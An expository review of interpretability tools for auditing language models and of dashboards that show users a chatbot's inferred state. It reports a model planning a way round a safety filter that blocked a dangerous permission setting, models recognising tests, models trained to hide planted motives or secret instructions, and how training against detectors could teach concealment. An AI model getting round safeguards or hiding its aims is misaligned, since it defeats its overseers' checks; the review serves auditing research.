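The UK AI Security Institute provided evidence that did not depend on the model's internals. In its simulations, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80 per cent of the time, more often than either earlier model. It can therefore recognise tests better than its unprompted writing suggests, which is consistent with the descriptions. In Anthropic's internal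 analysis of Mythos Preview, about 29 per cent of behavioural test transcripts showed unstated suspicion of being tested.

### An auditing agent and a planted motive

Researchers don't know the right answer in a real audit, so they also test their tools on models with a planted fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The model was then trained to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. The auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

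The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an autoencoder, an SAE or a search of the training data. The autoencoder and the SAE were trained on generic text without the invented documents. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder but no training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that explained what the habits had in common.

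If each audit had a 12 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten independent audits would succeed 72 per cent of the time. An auditor of a real model would still have to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

Two choices also helped the autoencoder. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Feature descriptions from autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for internal evidence, which the older rules undervalued. A report could now win by presenting evidence from the model's internals that identified its behaviour as reward-model bias, so one description with the right phrase could bring an agent close to a win.

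When the agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented paper almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages of training, and the autoencoder raised their success rate. It did not help them find many more of the individual habits in either case. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already found with a general motive.

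The autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the invented paper, and its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study in response to generic prompts. This hardly affects the finding that the misaligned model had learned about the paper, since both models share that information, but it greatly weakens any claim that the model was representing the paper while it wrote a particular recipe. Running the same autoencoder on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show which mentions of the paper come from the autoencoder's own weights.

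### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models, built on Gemma-2-9B, hinted at a secret word. Others assumed that the user was of a particular gender but denied knowing it. A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed an extra instruction written in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without mentioning the instruction.

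The oracle received one direct question and the activations from a prompt meant to make the model reveal its secret. It named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. The oracle was also much simpler to use, because the earlier methods were agents with several tools and a procedure tuned for each task. However, Karvonen and colleagues chose the better of two question wordings for each task, using separate validation prompts.

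The best method that did not use the model's internals was to make the model continue the user's message from an opening such as "The secret is…". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks but did worse on the other. An auditor should therefore try such prompts first, since they need no trained reader. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about detecting a model's false statements, where an oracle worked but so did simple prompting.

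Secret-keeping models are also easier to audit than ordinary ones because each has one planted behaviour, whereas normal training changes a model in many ways at once. The training data for the word and gender models was 90 per cent ordinary chat, to make the secrets less conspicuous, but the auditor still knows that there is a secret and roughly what kind.

### Harder tests of activation oracles

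In 2026, another group tried the published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to safety work and found them difficult to use. Many answers were too vague to be useful. A judge rated 49 per cent of 77 answers about the model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems as vague or generic. Other answers were specific but wrong, such as one that referred to the letters of "BANANA" when the problem was about arranging plates.

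| Task for the oracle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer | Ranked 60% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50% |
| Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem | Gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369 |
| Notice that a question lacks necessary information | Same verdict in 53 of 54 matched cases |
| Explain why the model is about to change its reasoning | About 10% correct and specific, or 5% after removing cases solvable from the text |

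The third test is the most informative because the text was the same in both conditions. The oracle received activations from neutral phrases such as "No, because it's a", which the model had written both for complete questions and for questions with a missing measurement. The oracle never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing. Its answers must have depended mostly on the phrase. The activations at those phrases may not have encoded the difference at all, which a probe could have checked.

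The group also tested whether an oracle could recover facts that Qwen suppresses about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It could, but an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well. In a control run without activations, the oracle revealed more on some questions than it did with them. Without this control, the method would have appeared to succeed. Training the oracle to answer questions had apparently weakened its own censorship, so the facts came from the oracle itself rather than from the activations.

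The oracles did better when the researchers steered the subject model towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected a change even when the steering was too weak for a model reading the output to notice one. When choosing among four possible reasons for a change in reasoning, the oracle was correct 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent from the text alone, though the test had only 15 questions.

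Most of these samples are small, and the results depend on the test. For example, the original Qwen oracle ranked pairs much more accurately on AObench's sycophancy test. Retraining made the oracles less vague but hardly more capable, so the harder failures probably remain. An oracle's answer is a reasonable basis for another experiment, but its failure to find a problem is not a good reason to believe there is none.

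### Directions and activations in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview combines several kinds of internal evidence, as the card for Opus 4.6 had done. They differ in what the auditors described and how they learned its meaning:

| Input | Source of its meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature (a direction) | Top-activating texts and the tokens it promotes | Flagging transcripts, comparing training stages, steering |
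| Steering vector (a direction) | The contrasting prompts it was made from | Suppressing awareness of testing |
| Emotion or persona vector (a direction) | Stories about an emotion, or text written in a persona | Finding causes of destructive actions |
| Activation at one token | Prose from the autoencoder's reader | Interpreting particular transcripts |

In both cards, the reader takes an activation from a single token as input. The auditors used older kinds of evidence to understand their directions, so the cards do not show whether a reader's description of a direction alone would help an audit.

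One coding session shows features and prose being used together. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features related to evasion and secrecy fired, but the autoencoder's prose described the workaround as something the task legitimately required. Anthropic considers the two compatible, because the model could represent that it was getting around a check without representing this as wrong. The model would have seemed guiltier from the secrecy label alone and more innocent from the prose alone.

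An auditor also could not have predicted the effects of steering from the labels in an Anthropic experiment, as with the disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B. Anthropic cut off real coding transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue them with various directions added. Features related to transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts but less likely in others, apparently by drawing attention to the transgression and prompting caution.

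SAE features also required little enough compute to be used for monitoring training. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each sampled transcript. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

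A feature for guilt over wrongdoing flagged one transcript. The model had been asked to delete some files but had emptied them instead, because a bug had left it without the deletion tool. The flag pointed to a broken training environment that engineers could repair, whether or not "guilt" was the right word. In the earlier monitoring of Opus 4.6, features for awareness of being tested fired for relevant reasons in about one training transcript in 1,000. The model had usually stated its suspicion in these transcripts, so a text search would have found many of them.

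### False alarms, missed cases and cost

Checking more tokens or features creates more chances for error. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. At one in 100, it would wrongly flag 39 per cent. The shares of transcripts flagged are therefore comparable only when the same number of tokens is sampled from each transcript. Errors also add up across feature thresholds. Twenty features that each flag 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts could together flag up to 20 per cent, which is why the sorting step is so important.

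Sampling tokens also misses information. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the model's output. The suspicion of a test appeared in only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If 20 tokens out of 5,000 carried the relevant information, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 18 per cent of the time. Choosing tokens near the statement of suspicion would not have helped, because even their descriptions did not mention a test. Other information may be hard to put into words at any token. The MAEM's failure to recover the three-digit codes suggests that the triggers of some backdoors may be of this kind.

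The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 generates about 500 tokens per activation, so fifty descriptions of one transcript take about 25,000 tokens, and describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts much longer than that, although audits often involve longer ones. Descriptions are therefore practical only for the few cases selected by a detector that uses less compute.

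### Training a model against its own descriptions

If descriptions reveal that a model intends to deceive, a developer might want to penalise such descriptions during training. Training could then reduce the penalty either by stopping the model from deceiving or by changing its activations so that the reader no longer detects the deception. Suppose a reader of the two-entry model works so that its output mentions deception whenever the second entry is large. Training could remove the deception or move the same information into the first entry, and the reader's output would be the same in both cases.

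Anthropic did not use feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had found. Repairing a missing tool puts little pressure on the model to hide anything. Repeatedly changing the training data until a particular feature stops activating would create more pressure, even without an explicit penalty, because the developer would be selecting for models that do not trigger that detector. A developer can guard against this by keeping some probes and readers out of every training decision and using them only for the final audit. Training a new reader on the finished model would be a further check, since it could learn representations that had changed too much for the old reader to recognise.

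## Use in products that show people a model's internal state

Unlike an auditor, who can follow up a suspicious description with experiments, a chatbot user sees one conversation and has no practical way to test what the model is doing. A product could show its users what the model has inferred about them, which traits are active in its replies, or what a steering control will change. Researchers have built prototypes of all three on open models, but the ones they have tested with users display scores instead of prose.

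### What a chatbot assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TalkTuner, the earliest of these prototypes, built on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model now long out of date. Next to an ordinary chat window, TalkTuner showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Linear probes produced each estimate, along with a confidence percentage. Users could pin an estimate at 0 or 100 per cent, which added a vector to the residual stream at ten layers, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer.

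The researchers trained one set of probes for the display and another for the controls. The control probes changed the model's answers as intended on 93 to 100 per cent of test questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 80 to 93 per cent for the display probes. The display probes were slightly better at reading the attributes, so the best direction for displaying an attribute is not always the best one for controlling it. The controls could also change more than a user would expect. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights, but it claimed there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low.

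Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked TalkTuner for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with controls for the third. After six turns, the probes' guesses about age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78 per cent of the time. The same probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on the synthetic conversations used for development. Over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

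Some of these mistakes were the model's, and the probes detected them correctly. One man saw on the display that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, and it was recommending dresses to him. A product should word such a line as "the model assumes you are a woman", so that it describes the model's state and not the user.

Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Participants strongly wanted to see the model's assumptions (6.1 on a seven-point scale), although five called the experience uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how well it guessed who they were. That is a poor reason for trust, since a chatbot can get someone's age right and still give bad advice.

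Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, later found similar directions in several other open-weight chatbots.

A dashboard of this kind covers only the attributes its makers chose. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) instead trained a *LatentQA* reader to answer questions in words, such as which nationality the model attributes to the user. They determined the right answer from the model's behaviour by adding a follow-up request to the conversation, such as where to renew a driving licence, and having another model judge which nationality the reply implied. They call this the model's revealed belief.

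On real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the reader's answer matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73 per cent of the time. It matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the reader was right about users' gender 47 per cent of the time, while asking the model gave the right answer 26 or 6 per cent of the time, depending on the form of the question. Reading the activations was more accurate than asking, but a product with these error rates would often misdescribe its users. The researchers scored the reader on multiple-choice questions, so the figures don't measure the quality of its prose.

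They tested whether they could control the model by adjusting its activations until the reader gave a different answer. When the reader used activations from a single middle layer, the model's behaviour often did not change with the answer. A reader that used activations from every layer worked much better. In a product, a single-layer reader could show that a user's correction had taken effect while the model's replies still relied on the old assumption.

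Choi and colleagues suggest using such readers for displays and for guardrails that stop a model from personalising its answers based on attributes the user did not mean to disclose. They did not test either use with users. Related work at Transluce could make the answers easier to check. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) turn the activations into a sparse list of concepts, which a model then uses to answer questions about the activations. A product could show this list next to the answer.

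### Which traits are active

Other prototypes display the chatbot's own traits. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. One group saw a circular chart of predicted traits, such as empathy, formality and sycophancy, before talking to the chatbot. To predict each trait, the researchers made a difference-of-means vector for it in Llama-3.2-3B and measured how far the activation at the end of the instructions pointed along that vector.

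Participants' expectations differed from the scores on eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. Nobody compared these expectations with the chatbot's replies, so participants may still have been right about how it would behave. Some of the scores were also weak measures of their trait. To check them, the researchers had a model write instructions at five levels of each trait. The intended level explained between 73 and 90 per cent of the variance in the scores for formality and four other traits, but only 34 per cent for hallucination. Seeing the chart did not change how often participants revised their chatbot's instructions. It did increase their trust in the chatbot, but that is of little benefit unless the trust depends on whether the chatbot deserves it.

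In a larger, later study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people chatted with Llama-3.1-8B for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. One group saw no display, another saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. The third group also saw a panel with the history of a trait and a notice in the chat naming the trait that had just changed most.

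Both charts brought participants' ratings 0.36 standard deviations closer to the scores, and the changing chart brought them 0.32 closer than the fixed one did. The charts also reduced overconfidence, which the earlier study gives no reason to expect. But the researchers judged accuracy against the same scores the charts displayed, so a participant who remembered the chart would have done well even if it was wrong about the chatbot.

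The scores seem to track behaviour in conversation more closely for some traits than for others. In simulated chats, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 to 0.69, whereas messages designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 to 0.14. Either the messages hardly made the model more sycophantic, or the score misses much of its sycophancy. The notice names only the largest change, so users would probably see it often for empathy and seldom for sycophancy, even though flattery is harder for them to notice on their own.

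### User traits in written descriptions

Natural language autoencoders describe whatever the reader picks up, without a list of attributes. In tests with known answers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions reveal a user's gender or occupation when it can be inferred from the context. They add that a language model given the full text would probably do well on these tests too, so a company that only wants to know a user's occupation doesn't need an autoencoder.

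The descriptions could be more useful to users for explaining odd replies. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the writer for a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. A user who saw this could have corrected the assumption. TalkTuner would not have helped, because first language was not one of its four attributes.

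The same openness is a problem for privacy. *Language Models Model Us* notes that users may not want a model to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or personal beliefs, whoever then uses the information. A written description turns such an inference into text that a company can store and search. It may mention a user's health or religion even though nobody asked about either, and it may be wrong. A product could limit the harm by producing descriptions only when the user asks for them and by not keeping them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues randomly sampled ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to have them used in training.

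Neuronpedia and Anthropic offer an interactive page where anyone can generate autoencoder descriptions for several open models. The descriptions are in prose, with no measured probability that a given sentence is true. Anthropic warns that they can be wrong and gives an example in which a description attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Visitors can catch that error by rereading the prompt, but they can't check a sentence about the model's reasoning this way. The page does not show users of Claude what Claude represents during their conversations.

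### A control labelled "formal tone"

Suppose a company adds a slider called "formal tone" to a writing assistant. Its engineers made the steering vector from pairs of formal and casual texts, but most of the formal texts were contracts and business letters. The label is then too broad, because the vector produces only the formality of legal and business writing. A user who turns up the slider for a letter of condolence might get legal phrasing such as "We hereby acknowledge your loss".

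A meter next to the slider would not reveal the problem. Suppose it uses the score from the 2026 study, where a is the current activation:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

When the slider adds αv to the activation, the score becomes

(a + αv) · v / ‖v‖² = s + α

In the two-entry model, if v = (0, 3) and a = (5, 0), then s = 0. Setting the slider to 0.5 changes the activation to (5, 1.5) and the score to 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 0.5. If the meter reads the layer and token where the slider acts, it rises by exactly the amount the user chose, whatever the model writes next.

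The engineers therefore have to test the output. Suppose they try the slider on two kinds of letter, and judges who don't know the setting compare the results with unsteered versions:

| Letters (invented figures) | More formal | Unwanted legal wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 business letters | 90 | 5 |
| 100 letters of condolence | 85 | 60 |

The second column shows why users would complain about a slider labelled "formal tone", although the label would look good if the company reported only that the slider makes 87.5 per cent of letters more formal. A better label would be "business and legal wording", with a note that the slider added unwanted legal wording to 60 of 100 personal letters in tests. The panel could also show a short text of each kind before and after steering, including one that went wrong. Most people would understand the slider's limits faster from two such pairs than from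 a definition.

A reader could help the engineers find the fault before users do. If its descriptions of the vector keep mentioning contracts, or the example texts it generates are all business letters, the engineers know which letters to test. They could then rename the slider or make a new vector from more varied formal texts.

The error rate should be measured on text like what users write. TalkTuner's probes were at least 16 percentage points less accurate on real conversations than on synthetic ones, though part of the drop reflects the model's own wrong guesses. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter instructions got stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a formality reading could change even when the tone does not. The meter and the slider also need separate error rates.

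### Trust in fluent text

A paragraph about what the model is considering is easier to mistake for fact than a score of 60 per cent, which at least looks like a measurement that could be off. The paragraph's specific details make it convincing, but they are also the part most often false. Karny and colleagues (2026) cite research in which explanations shown with a model's answers raised users' trust even when they misrepresented how the model had reached those answers. The effect depended more on how the explanations were presented than on whether they were correct. When users could read a model's reasoning, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer. These studies did not involve descriptions of activations, which users are even less able to check.

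Users can check a description's claims about themselves. A nurse who is correctly described as one may also believe the next sentence, for instance that the model is confident about a drug dose. Ten TalkTuner participants trusted the chatbot more when it guessed right about them, which suggests that this risk is real.

No published study appears to test how ordinary users respond to prose generated from directions or activations. The studies of scores and charts can't substitute for one, because a chart contains no invented names or motives. A useful experiment would show some participants descriptions from their own conversation and others descriptions from a stranger's conversation on the same subject. If both groups trusted the descriptions equally, the trust would come from the writing. Participants would also have to predict the chatbot's next replies, so that researchers could judge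 accuracy against what the chatbot wrote rather than against the display.
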